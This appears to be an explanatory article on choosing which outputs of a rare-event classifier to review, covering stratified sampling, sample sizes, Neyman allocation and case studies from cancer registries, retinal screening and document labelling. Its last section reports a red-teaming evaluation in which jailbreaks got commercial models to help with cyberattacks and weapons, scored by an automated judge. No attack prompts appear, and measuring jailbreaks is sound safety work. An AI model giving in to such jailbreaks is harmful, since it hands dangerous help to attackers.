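# Choosing which outputs of a rare-event classifier to review: stratified samples, sample sizes and risk-based allocation

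## The four kinds of result and the sampling rules behind a review

A rare-event classifier is a program that searches a large collection for something uncommon, such as a cancer in a hospital's reports, a phishing message in a mail system or a banned video on a website. It scores each item and flags those that score above a cut-off called the decision threshold. Because the target is rare, the classifier flags few items and leaves very many unflagged, and both groups contain mistakes. To measure and study these mistakes, people review some of the items, deciding for themselves what each one is. Review is slow, and the reviewers are often doctors, lawyers or trained moderators, so they can check only a small part of either group.

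What reviewers can learn depends on which items they read. If they read 300 flagged items, they learn a good deal about false alarms but nothing about what the classifier missed. If they instead pick 300 items at random from the whole collection, they may find only a handful of the cases the classifier is meant to detect. The rules for choosing better come mostly from survey statistics, which deals with learning about a whole population from a part of it.

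### Four cells and three rates

Set against the truth, the classifier's output falls into four groups, or cells. A flagged item is a true positive if it really has the property and a false positive if it does not. An unflagged item is a false negative if it has the property and a true negative if it does not. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, give a small invented example, an algorithm that searches 1,100 patient records for a disease:

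| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (predicted positive) | 98 true positives | 2 false positives | 100 |
| Not flagged (predicted negative) | 60 false negatives | 940 true negatives | 1,000 |
| Total | 158 | 942 | 1,100 |

Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, here 98 of 100. Recall, which they call sensitivity, is the share of truly positive items that the classifier flagged, here 98 of 158, or 62%. Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly positive, here 158 of 1,100, or about 14%. Bhasin and colleagues give 9.1%, which is the share that the algorithm flagged. Accuracy, the share of items that the classifier gets right, is of little use for rare events, because at a prevalence of 2% a program that never flags anything is 98% accurate and has a recall of zero.

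### The benchmark label and the truth

Filling in such a table requires knowing the truth about each item, but in practice people usually score a classifier against labels that already exist, such as a registry entry, an earlier coder's decision or a published answer key. These benchmark labels can be wrong, so a "false positive" may only be a disagreement between the classifier and the benchmark. A reviewer who looks at the item afresh gives it an adjudicated label, which is treated as the truth. The overturn rate of a cell is the share of its reviewed items whose benchmark label the reviewer reverses.

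When a model's answer disagrees with a benchmark, the benchmark can be at fault nearly every time. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined answers by language models that physics tests had scored as wrong. On three tests that draw on public exercises and examinations, they traced 148 of 152 supposed errors (97%) to a faulty question, answer key or grading program, and four to the model. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) where the key had the equivalent √6P/18. The physicists looked only at questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so the 97% does not describe the tests as a whole. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a lower rate for ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures on which image classifiers fail. About 36% of its images have a wrong label by human judgement.

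If every one of 10,000 items is either positive or negative, and a classifier errs on 2% of them and the benchmark on 1%, independently of each other, the two disagree on about 296 items. The benchmark is wrong on 98 of those, or about one in three, and that proportion rises as the classifier improves. Both are wrong on two other items, which appear to be true positives or true negatives, so a reviewer who checks only disagreements will miss them. Real errors are seldom independent, because an item that confuses one judge tends to confuse another, so more errors than this usually go unnoticed among the agreements.

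Which results a reviewer can skip therefore depends on whether a benchmark exists. With a benchmark, the reviewer can list the apparent false negatives separately and leave the true negatives unread, though the work on cancer reports and retinal images shows the drawback of doing so. Without one, the reviewer cannot skip only the true negatives, because nothing distinguishes them in advance from the false negatives among the unflagged outputs. The reviewer can either skip all the unflagged outputs and give up on measuring recall, or sample them and accept that nearly everything in the sample will be a true negative.

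### How many reviews a rate needs

Suppose the reviewer wants to estimate a proportion p, such as precision, to within a margin e either way. The usual number of reviews is

n = z²p(1 − p)/e²

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula comes from the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n): set z standard errors equal to e and solve for n. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so someone with no idea of p can safely use that value. With a margin of 5 percentage points it gives 384 reviews, the standard case in NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, a tool from an Indian institute for animal-disease statistics. A precision near 0.9 needs only 139. Halving the margin quadruples the work. The size of the pile hardly matters once it is large: 384 reviews do about as well for ten million flagged items as for fifty thousand.

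A margin of 5 percentage points is too wide to be useful for a rate of one in a thousand. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, therefore express the margin as a fraction r of the rate p, which turns the formula into n = z²(1 − p)/(r²p). Estimating a rate of 0.001 to within 40% of its value takes about 24,000 reviews, and a rate of 0.0001 takes about 240,000. In both cases the reviewer finds about 24 positives, because the estimate's relative precision depends far more on the number of positives found than on the number of items reviewed.

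Recall has the same difficulty, because only truly positive items count towards it. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) reports that the number of reviews needed in a simple random sample is proportional to R(1 − R)/(w²ε), where R is recall, w the margin and ε the prevalence. The matching expression for accuracy has no ε, so random samples measure accuracy tolerably well. For a recall near 0.9 and a margin of 5 points, the sample must contain 139 positives, the same number as the total reviews calculated above. Finding that many means reading about 7,000 items at 2% prevalence and about 139,000 at 0.1%.

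Few teams have the resources for this, and Bhasin and colleagues work out how precisely a smaller review can estimate recall. At 2% prevalence, 500 random reviews turn up about 10 positives. If the classifier flagged nine of them, estimated recall is 0.9, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.60 to 0.98. Bhasin and colleagues print 0.995 for the upper end. The data would fit both a classifier that misses four positives in ten and one that misses almost none. The other 490 reviews, nearly all of true negatives, add nothing to the recall estimate.

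That interval comes from Wilson's formula. With p̂ for the observed proportion, its two ends are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), would give 0.71 to 1.09 for nine out of ten, but recall cannot exceed 1. *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, notes that the lower end can similarly fall below zero. A nominal 95% interval can also contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time, which users cannot see from the result. For a true rate of 0.005, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the interval contains the rate 94.5% of the time with 591 observations, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend Wilson's interval or the Jeffreys interval, a closely related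 Bayesian method.

Reviewers often find no positives in a batch of unflagged items. The usual confidence interval then has zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is certain to be zero. The rule of three instead gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n after n reviews with no positives. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no positives in n reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. Drug-safety staff apply the rule to side effects that no trial patient had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they can also apply it to subgroups, using each subgroup's own n.

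The limit can be very loose for a classifier. Suppose the classifier has flagged 2,000 true positives and left a million items unflagged. If reviewers check 300 of the unflagged items and find no positives, up to 1% of the unflagged items could still be positives. That would mean 10,000 missed positives and a recall of 17%.

### Strata and sampling weights

The way out is to stop sampling everything at one rate. The reviewer divides the items into strata, groups that each have their own sampling rate, and the flagged and unflagged items are the obvious pair to begin with. Each reviewed item then stands for a known number of items in the population. This number is its sampling weight, and it equals one divided by the item's chance of selection. If stratum h holds Nₕ items and the reviewer reads nₕ of them at random, the weight is Nₕ/nₕ, and the estimated total of positives is

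T̂ = Σₕ (Nₕ/nₕ) × (positives found in stratum h)

In the example of the 1,100 patient records, leaving out the weights inflates recall. Reviewers read 50 of the 100 flagged records and 50 of the 1,000 unflagged ones. They find 49 true positives, one false positive, three false negatives and 47 true negatives. Unweighted, these counts give a recall of 49/52, or 0.942. But each reviewed flagged record represents two records and each reviewed unflagged one represents 20, so the estimate should be 98/(98 + 60), or 0.620. Precision needs no correction because it depends only on the flagged stratum. Bhasin and colleagues call this mistake verification bias, and built a web calculator to correct it after repeatedly encountering it in their own and their collaborators' validation work.

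The corrected recall is still very uncertain, because the estimate of 60 missed patients rests on three charts. The Wilson interval for three in 50 is about 2% to 16%, or 21 to 162 missed patients, which puts recall between about 0.38 and 0.82. The interval that Bhasin and colleagues report, 0.553 to 0.683, is far too narrow.

Weighting can also lower an estimated error rate. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited a test of whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws. A language model labelled every task twice for inconsistencies in its materials, and the two labels agreed on 1,400 tasks. A blind review then covered 90 of those 1,400, with extra reviews for the suspicious categories. Reviewers found two wrong labels, both among the 25 tasks they read from a stratum of 149. The unweighted error rate is 2 in 90, or 2.2%. Weighted by stratum size,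 the two errors represent about 12 of the 1,400 tasks, or 0.85%. Ding and Wu warn that strata with no observed errors may still contain some, as the rule of three implies for any clean sample.

### Dividing the reviews among the strata

With a fixed number of reviews to spend, how many should each stratum get? The answer turns on the variance of the estimate. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, derive it for accuracy; for a total of positives it is

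Var(T̂) = Σₕ Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ

leaving out a small correction for sampling without replacement. Sₕ is the standard deviation within the stratum, which for a yes-or-no property with rate pₕ is about √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). A stratum adds most to the variance when it is large, mixed and thinly sampled. Neyman allocation makes the sum as small as possible for a given total n:

nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / Σₖ NₖSₖ

so that each stratum gets reviews in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, introduced the rule to survey practice, although Tchuprow had derived it in 1923, as *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history in Statistics Canada's journal, points out. Later users commonly learned it from William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques*, whose 1977 edition remains a standard reference.

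In an example collection of 20,000 items, the classifier flags 400 with a precision of 0.8, and 0.5% of the 19,600 unflagged items are positive. That gives 320 true positives and 98 false negatives, so recall is 320/418, or 0.77. The standard deviations are 0.4 in the flagged stratum and about 0.07 in the unflagged one. Multiplying them by the stratum sizes gives 160 and about 1,383, so Neyman's rule assigns 52 of 500 reviews to the flagged items and 448 to the unflagged ones. Flagged items make up 2% of the collection and get 10% of the reviews. The table compares this with other ways of allocating the same 500 reviews. Its recall ranges use a normal approximation on the log-odds scale.

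| Design | Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Standard error of the estimated total (true value 418) | Rough 95% range for recall (true value 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 10 | about 490 | 128 | 0.44 to 0.93 |
| Strata in proportion to size | 10 | 490 | 80 | 0.47 to 0.92 |
| Neyman allocation | 52 | 448 | 69 | 0.47 to 0.92 |
| Equal split | 250 | 250 | 88 | 0.36 to 0.95 |

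Neyman's split nearly halves the standard error compared with a simple random sample, but it improves the recall estimate very little. Bhasin and colleagues favour sampling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged items, partly because they expect this to make recall estimates more precise. In this example it makes them less precise, because the uncertainty in recall comes almost entirely from the few positives among the unflagged items, and an equal split takes nearly half the reviews away from those items.

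Neyman's rule also gives the best split for only one quantity at a time. Reviewing 52 flagged and 448 unflagged items is best for estimating the total number of positives. For recall, the best split would be about 17 flagged and 483 unflagged, and for precision all 500 reviews would go to flagged items. Even 483 unflagged reviews would find only two or three false negatives. A reviewer who wants a usable estimate of recall has to divide the unflagged items so that the false negatives are concentrated in a small group, for instance by bands of classifier score, as YouTube does.

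The rule also needs the standard deviations before anyone has reviewed anything. For this reason, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring live classifiers, and give each stratum reviews in proportion to its size. Kumar and Raj suggest a pilot: label a few items in every stratum, estimate the standard deviations, then allocate the remaining reviews by the rule. They concede that a small pilot gives poor estimates and a large one uses up the budget by dividing it equally among the strata. Poor estimates are a severe problem when events are rare. A pilot of 20 items from the unflagged pile in the example would contain no positives nine times out of ten. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the rule would assign no more reviews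 to that pile, which holds every missed case.

In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) estimated the accuracy of image classifiers under several designs and found that Neyman allocation could do worse than a simple random sample when the standard deviations were badly guessed. They recommend proportional allocation by default, and Neyman allocation only when the scores behind the guesses are well calibrated, meaning that predictions with a score of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. This advice is sound for estimating accuracy, but for a rare event, proportional allocation would give the flagged pile in the example only 10 reviews, too few for a useful estimate of precision. It seems wiser to set a minimum number of reviews for every stratum, guess the miss rate on the high side, and divide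 the remaining reviews by Neyman allocation.

### Finding errors and estimating rates

Everything so far concerns estimating a rate, but many reviews are meant to find errors, so that someone can correct the labels, repair the classifier or understand why it makes mistakes. A random sample finds few errors when they are rare. In one of Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's datasets, a proprietary collection of 342,035 items, the classifier errs 0.44% of the time, so 500 random reviews would turn up about two errors. A reviewer looking for errors does better to check disagreements, items close to the threshold and categories with a bad record than to read several hundred obvious true negatives.

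*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service selects some tax returns to estimate unpaid tax and others to collect it. Each year the agency draws a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns and examines them almost line by line. It uses these audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which one recent estimate put at $441 billion. To collect unpaid tax, it separately audits returns with a risk score that singles them out. The agency does not use these risk-selected audits to estimate the part of the tax gap that comes from individual under-reporting, but it does use the random audits to train the risk score.

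Henderson and colleagues also used past audit data to test designs in which one sample serves both to find unpaid tax and to make population estimates. In their simplest design, the agency always audits the returns with the highest predicted adjustment and uses a model to estimate the rest of the population. This collected plenty of tax, but the population estimates were substantially biased. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias but wasn't guaranteed to remove it. Their own proposal gives riskier returns a higher chance of selection, leaves every return some chance, and uses weights to correct for the unequal chances. It found about as much unpaid tax as the other methods and gave an unbiased estimate, but with a larger variance.

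The weights work only if the reviewer knows each item's chance of selection, so a team that wants to use one set of reviews both to find errors and to estimate rates has to record those chances when it draws the sample. An item with no chance of selection, such as a true negative in a review of disagreements, has no weight. Reviewers then can't estimate how often the labels in that cell are wrong, however many errors they find elsewhere.

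## Cancer reports and retinal images: reviewing disagreements with existing labels

A team that already has labels for its items often reviews only the false positives and false negatives, where the classifier and the label disagree. There are few of these items, and in each one either the classifier or the label must be wrong, so little reading is wasted. A cancer registry in Kentucky and a hospital in Spain both reviewed their classifiers this way. Both also collected other data that can be used to work out how much such a review misses.

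### Pathology reports in Kentucky

The Kentucky Cancer Registry often first learns of a cancer from a pathology report, the text in which a laboratory doctor describes a tissue sample. Its staff have to pick out the "reportable" ones, which describe a condition that US cancer registries must record. Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, trained a classifier to do this and tested it on 418,166 reports that they had kept out of training. (They also print the total as 418,516, but their two classes add up to the smaller figure.) They give the size of the two disagreement cells, and the other two follow by subtraction:

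| | Labelled reportable | Labelled non-reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 154,102 true positives | 25,448 false positives |
| Not flagged | 478 false negatives | 238,138 true negatives |

By these labels 37% of the reports are reportable, so the rare event here is a miss, which happens in about one report in 875. The team made misses rare by training versions with different penalties for errors and choosing the one that missed the fewest reportable reports while wrongly flagging under 10% of the non-reportable ones. A version without any extra penalty would have missed about 3,700 reportable reports and raised only about 5,500 false alarms. The choice of operating point therefore also determines how many reports there are to review in each disagreement cell.

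The labels came from two sources. A single specialist had quickly sorted about half of the reports, with instructions to keep anything that might be a cancer case. An older classifier, trained in Seattle, had marked the other half non-reportable, and no person had checked them.

The researchers reviewed a random sample of 30 of the 478 false negatives. They found nothing reportable in 26 of them, including some with explicit negative findings ("Negative for malignant cells"). The other four were real misses: a benign brain condition, a rare head and neck cancer, a condition of the renal pelvis and a malignant cervical condition. All four were unusual cases that the training data may have covered poorly.

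The overturn rate is 26 in 30, or 87%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 70% to 95%. Applying this rate to the cell's 478 apparent misses gives an estimate of about 414 label errors and about 64 real misses, with a 95% interval of 25 to 142 for the real misses.

It is harder to extrapolate from the false positives. The researchers again read 30 and found that nine were reportable after all. Four described obvious cancers in common sites, three described a reportable but non-malignant condition of the womb lining, and two described rare cancers. The other 21 were mostly non-reportable skin and cervical conditions, non-reportable stomach and bowel tumours, and ambiguously worded reports. Nine in 30 is 30%, with an interval from 17% to 48%. Multiplying 30% by 25,448 would give about 7,600 wrong labels.

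But that multiplication assumes a simple random sample, and the researchers took ten reports from each of three sets of very different sizes. Based on the error rates Hands and colleagues give for each set, about 2,050 of the false positives belong to patients whom the registry had already linked to a cancer case, about 13,800 are unlinked reports that the specialist had sorted, and about 9,600 are reports that the Seattle classifier had rejected. Each reviewed report represents about 205, 1,380 or 960 false positives, depending on its set. The paper does not break the nine overturned labels down by set. They would represent about 1,850 wrong labels (7% of the false positives) if all nine came from the linked reports, but about 12,400 (49%) if all nine came from the unlinked reports that the specialist had sorted. Sampling error adds further uncertainty.

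### The errors among the agreements

The registry also ran a more careful review, in which it sampled 300 reports labelled reportable and 300 labelled non-reportable, regardless of the classifier's predictions. Two specialists who had not assigned the original labels read each report independently, and a third settled their differences. They reversed 62 of the 300 reportable labels (21%, interval 16% to 26%) and one of the 300 non-reportable labels. Even with written guidelines, the specialists found it hard to decide which reports were reportable. Before adjudication, one had counted 247 reportable reports among the 600, and the other 219.

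The classifier had flagged 61 of the 62 reports that lost their reportable label, so these 61 had counted as true positives. Because nearly all reports with a reportable label are in the true-positive cell, the sample suggests that about 20% of that cell's 154,102 labels, or roughly 31,000, are wrong. Reading all 478 false negatives would have found about 414 wrong labels but none of these 31,000.

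The classifier and the specialist make the same mistakes, probably because the classifier learned from labels made in the same hurry and with the same instruction to keep doubtful reports. Measured against the existing labels, precision is 86%. Correcting only the false positives, with 30% of them overturned, would raise it to about 90%, but the 600-report review gave an estimate near 69%. Work on automated judges of AI models has found a similar bias from correcting only disagreements.

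The two reviews also conflict about the false positives. At the classifier's error rate, about 29 of the 300 non-reportable labels in the larger review should have belonged to false positives, and the specialists reversed one of them, or 3%. The figure in the smaller review was 30%, and chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Linked reports made up far more than their share of the smaller review. Its readers were also the paper's authors, who call their findings "not rigorous", while registry specialists applied the official coding rules in the larger one. The larger review seems the better guide to the reversal rate, but the smaller one was more useful for learning what kinds of report the classifier tends to misclassify.

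With sampling weights, the review implies that about 30% of the holdout reports are reportable, down from 37% by the original labels. The paper's statement that estimated prevalence "declined from 0.500 to 0.398" could mislead readers, because the 0.500 only reflects the decision to draw 300 reports of each kind.

About 271 of the 600 reports were true negatives, and the specialists reversed none of those labels. By the rule of three, up to 1.1% of all true negatives could still be reportable, which would be about 2,600 missed reports. Recall would then be about 98%, compared with 99.95% if there were none. Ignoring the true negatives has little effect on the recall estimate here because there are only about two of them for each real positive, but there may be a hundred or more when the target is rare.

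### Retinal images in Navarre

At the University Hospital of Navarre in Spain, general practitioners screen photographs of diabetic patients' eyes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. They refer a patient to an ophthalmologist if the damage is more than mild or if the photographs are too poor to judge. Since July 2020, a program called NaIA-RD, which the regional health service built for the hospital, has shown them a proposal to refer or not to refer before they decide. In *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025) compared these proposals with the doctors' decisions on 22,962 sets of photographs, using the doctors' decisions as the benchmark.

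The doctors referred only 180 patients whom NaIA-RD had proposed not to refer, and the researchers checked all of these false negatives against the grades that ophthalmologists had given at the next stage of screening. Of these patients, 150 had no apparent retinopathy, 12 had a mild form, two had a moderate form and one had a severe form. The rest had unreadable photographs. (The printed number of unreadable sets is 29, which would bring the total to 194, so the correct number is probably 15.) An ophthalmologist who looked again at the severe case found no signs of disease, and the researchers attributed the grade to a data error. Since the researchers checked all 180 cases, these results have no sampling error and need no confidence interval.

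However, they include only misses that a doctor noticed, and the doctors had seen the program's proposal before deciding. Before the launch, three ophthalmologists had labelled a test set of 489 eyes, whether or not NaIA-RD would flag them. NaIA-RD missed 7.5% of the eyes that needed referral. Among 122 screening decisions from the same set, the general practitioners had referred only 43% of the patients who needed it, so they are a weak check on the program. Patients missed by both are counted among the roughly 16,600 true negatives, which nobody re-examined. Pinto and colleagues write that the program has missed no case worse than moderate, but they rightly add that this covers only the cases that doctors referred.

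The false positives were far more numerous, at about 3,000, because doctors rejected about half of the program's referral proposals. The researchers wanted the most difficult and meaningful of these cases, so they chose 328 sets of photographs from 2020 and 2021 that the doctor had graded as mild retinopathy. An ophthalmologist who did not know the earlier grades judged 306 of the 328 referable, or 93%. If the 328 are typical of rejected proposals with a mild grade in those two years, the interval for the referable share is 90% to 96%.

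The 93% can't be applied to all 3,000 false positives. The chosen cases were all graded mild, one step below the referral line, so the doctor had already seen some damage and disagreed with the program only about how much. In many of the others, the doctor saw no damage at all, or the program had classed the photographs as too poor to read. The share of photograph sets that NaIA-RD classed as unreadable rose during those years, from 12% in 2019 to 21% in 2021, and the doctors responded by accepting poorer pictures. These other cases had no chance of selection, so the 328 can't represent them. The overturn rate for the whole cell could be anywhere from about 10%, if the doctor was right about every unreviewed false positive, to about 99%, if the doctor was wrong about all of them.

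Hard cases were a sensible choice for the researchers' immediate question, whether the program was malfunctioning. They also concluded that doctors were right to contradict it "in only 7% of the studies", but this holds only for the group they selected. If they had read another 100 sets drawn at random from the rest of the cell and weighted the two groups by size, they could have estimated the overturn rate for all the false positives to within about ten percentage points.

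### Dividing reviews among the four cells

An invented example shows the trade-off in dividing reviews among the four cells when the target is rare. Suppose that comparing a classifier's outputs with the benchmark labels for 100,000 items gives 450 true positives, 450 false positives, 150 false negatives and 98,950 true negatives. Suppose also that careful reviewers would overturn 5% of the labels among the true positives, 30% among both the false positives and the false negatives, and 0.1% among the true negatives.

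By the benchmark, recall is 450 out of 600, or 75%. Now correct the labels one cell at a time, using expected numbers:

- The true positives lose 22.5 items that are not really positive, which leaves 427.5.
- The false positives contribute 135 items that are positive after all, so the classifier has flagged 562.5 real positives.
- The false negatives lose 45 items, which leaves 105 real misses.

Recall is now 562.5/(562.5 + 105), or about 84%. But 0.1% of the 98,950 items counted as true negatives, or about 99, are also positives that the classifier and the benchmark both missed. Including them lowers recall to 562.5/(562.5 + 105 + 99), or about 73%. A team that reviewed every item in the three small cells but none of the true negatives would have moved its estimate from 75% to 84%, further from the correct 73%.

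To estimate the total number of positives, Neyman allocation multiplies each cell's size by its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the overturn rate. This gives 98 for the true positives, 206 for the false positives, 69 for the false negatives and 3,128 for the true negatives. The true negatives therefore get 3,128/3,501, or about 89%, of the reviews. With 1,000 reviews to spend, the result is as follows:

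| Cell | Items | Wrong labels in the cell | Reviews under Neyman allocation | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 450 | 22.5 | 28 | 1.4 |
| False positives | 450 | 135 | 59 | 17.7 |
| False negatives | 150 | 45 | 20 | 5.9 |
| True negatives | 98,950 | 99 | 893 | 0.9 |

The reviewers would find about 26 wrong labels. With 50 more reviews, they could check every item in the three small cells and find about 200. Reviewing 1,000 true negatives would uncover about one error, while reviewing all 450 false positives would uncover 135, a rate of 30%. The share of reviews given to true negatives rises to about 95% for estimating recall and falls to zero for estimating precision.

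Yet even 893 reviews of true negatives would give a very imprecise estimate of the hidden positives in that cell. The reviewers would have about a 40% chance of finding none, and if they found one, it would represent 111 others. The standard error of the estimate would be about 105, more than the 99 hidden positives being estimated.

A smaller sample can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose the reviewers read 300 true negatives and find no errors, as they would about three times in four. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean about 990 hidden positives and a recall of only 34%.

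Some teams review in waves and recalculate the allocation after each one, rather than estimating overturn rates from a single pilot. *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025) tests this approach on patient records and notes that a stratum's allocation can still drop to zero, as it can after a small pilot. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes a method based on Thompson sampling, which draws each uncertain quantity at random from the values still consistent with the data. This should keep a stratum from being dropped because one wave happened to find no overturned labels, but it doesn't reduce the number of reviews needed to find hidden positives.

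### When to leave the true negatives unread

Skipping the true negatives is sound when the purpose is to find and understand errors, to repair as many labels as possible, or to estimate precision. It is also the only realistic choice for many teams that can review a few hundred items and have a hundred thousand in that cell. They can still publish a recall figure if they describe it as an upper limit, because hidden positives among the true negatives can only lower recall. The 84% in the example is such a limit, apart from sampling error in the other cells.

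The team would need strong grounds for thinking there are very few hidden positives before presenting 84% as the actual recall. In the example, eight hidden positives would lower recall by one percentage point, and showing by sampling that there are no more than eight would take over 30,000 reviews without a single error. Realistically, the team has to rely on knowing how the benchmark was made. The Kentucky specialist kept doubtful reports and, as one would expect, 62 of the 63 label errors were among the positives. The doctors in Navarre referred sparingly, so their errors are more likely to be among the negatives. A recall figure that ignores the true negatives therefore deserves much less trust there. Where a missed case has serious consequences, some institutions, including courts and a leukaemia laboratory, formally test their negatives.

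People overlook more positives when positives are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A reviewer of true negatives who has read 400 clean items in a row may well miss a positive in the 401st. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied the effect on DiagnosUs, a platform where many people label medical images. They kept the share of positives among the unlabelled images at 20% and varied it among the practice images, for which labellers received the correct answer. Balanced practice images reduced the misses, as did asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. A team that samples its true negatives can use both measures. Without them, an overturn rate of zero may partly reflect positives that reviewers missed.

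### Why true positives still need some review

True positives are also worth reviewing, because the classifier and the benchmark can both be wrong in the same way, as the Kentucky reports show. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, measured how common this is in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Researchers use the collection to test programs that sort documents into 16 types. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every label and found about 10.5% of them wrong.

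Because the whole collection had been checked, Larson and Leach could measure how many of these errors a review of disagreements would have caught. They trained eleven models on the original labels and looked at each test page where a model's answer differed from the label. Depending on the model, those pages contained between 23.5% and 38.4% of the wrong or doubtful labels. The rest were on pages where the model agreed with the label. The errors were systematic. Of the 3,878 pages labelled as letters that the reviewers moved to another type, 84% were memos. A model trained on thousands of memos labelled as letters learns to classify such memos as letters, so it agrees with the wrong labels.

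The other danger is that a classifier gives the right answer for a bad reason. Most pages in the collection carry an identification code stamped on them during the lawsuits. A program that saw only features of these codes still named the right type 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. One leading model lost 11 points of accuracy when the researchers removed the codes. Some pages contain only a notice that the image is unavailable. The test set has 54 of these, and all 45 classifiers that the researchers trained on the original labels called every one an advertisement. The benchmark also labelled 43 of them advertisements, so the classifiers got credit for recognising advertisements. Reading the classifiers' errors could not reveal this, because those 43 answers were counted as correct. A reviewer of true positives should therefore check whether the label is right and what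 in the item justifies the flag.

A modest sample of true positives is often enough. If reviewers overturn none of sixty, the upper limit on the overturn rate is about 5%. In Kentucky, a sample of that size would have included about a dozen wrong labels, enough to justify a larger review. Mixing true positives with the disagreements also helps keep the review blind, because reviewers who know that every item is a disputed negative may start to expect one answer.

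### When to review a whole cell

The usual formula for sample size assumes that the cell is much larger than the sample. For a small cell of N items, the number of reviews falls from n₀ to

n = n₀/(1 + (n₀ − 1)/N)

because each item read is one fewer left unknown. To estimate a 30% overturn rate to within 5 points, n₀ is 323. Among the example's 450 false positives the formula gives 188 reviews. Among its 150 false negatives it gives 103, and at that point it makes sense to read the other 47 as well. The team then has an exact count and a full list of labels to correct, and no longer has to worry about how it drew the sample. Pinto and colleagues did this with their 180 false negatives. Kentucky's 478 were within reach too, for fewer reviews than the 600 that the registry spent on its other sample.

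Reviewing every item in a small cell is especially worthwhile when each might be an undiagnosed patient. Sycz, Dabrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Ensemble Machine Learning Models for the Detection of Primary Myelofibrosis*, searched Polish hospital records for a rare blood cancer. They had 67 confirmed patients and 110,000 controls, whom they counted as negative because their records contained no related diagnosis code or mention of the disease. Two panels of physicians reviewed all 150 false positives of the best model. Five turned out to have the cancer, and six more were suspected cases awaiting a biopsy. A random sample of 30 would have included one of the five on average, and none about a third of the time.

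Reading every record still left some labels unresolved, because 72 of the patients had never had the tests needed to tell whether they had the disease. Biopsies had ruled it out in 41 others.

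## Automated judges of AI models: what happens when only disagreements are re-examined

Developers who test an AI model collect far more of its answers than people can read, so they usually have another language model score them. This automated judge is a classifier that flags answers with some property, such as dangerous instructions or a false claim, and its error rate has to be measured. Commonly, people label a few hundred answers, compare their labels with the judge's verdicts, and re-examine the answers where the two differ. This corrects labelling mistakes, but it also makes the judge seem more accurate than it is unless reviewers re-examine some of the answers where the two agreed.

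### A jailbreak evaluator and its 84 disputed verdicts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it would normally refuse. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried jailbreaks on seven commercial models, asking for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. A small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each response from 0 to 1 on compliance with the harmful request, relevance to it, and how much of a list of expected harmful content it contained. A response counted as a successful jailbreak if it scored at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on content.

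Five of the team's red-teamers (people who attack systems to find their weaknesses) labelled 600 responses to validate this evaluator. 400 responses came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the evaluator had flagged about half of those. The other 200 were chosen at random from the responses of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two models that rarely gave in. The evaluator disagreed with the red-teamers' labels on 84 of the 600 responses.

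The team then re-labelled all 84 cases blind. Reviewers saw only the request and the response, not the evaluator's verdict or the original label. They confirmed 58 of the 74 false negatives as jailbreaks and reclassified the other 16 as harmless. They also re-labelled two of the ten false positives as jailbreaks.

| | First comparison | After re-labelling the 84 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 186 | 188 |
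| False positives | 10 | 8 |
| False negatives | 74 | 58 |
| True negatives | 330 | 346 |
| Share of non-jailbreaks wrongly flagged | 10/340 (2.9%) | 8/354 (2.3%) |
| Share of jailbreaks missed | 74/260 (28.5%) | 58/246 (23.6%) |
| Evaluator and label agree | 516/600 (86.0%) | 534/600 (89.0%) |

The first labellers labelled five of GPT-5.5's responses as jailbreaks, and the evaluator had flagged none of the five. On second reading, the reviewers decided that none of them was a jailbreak.

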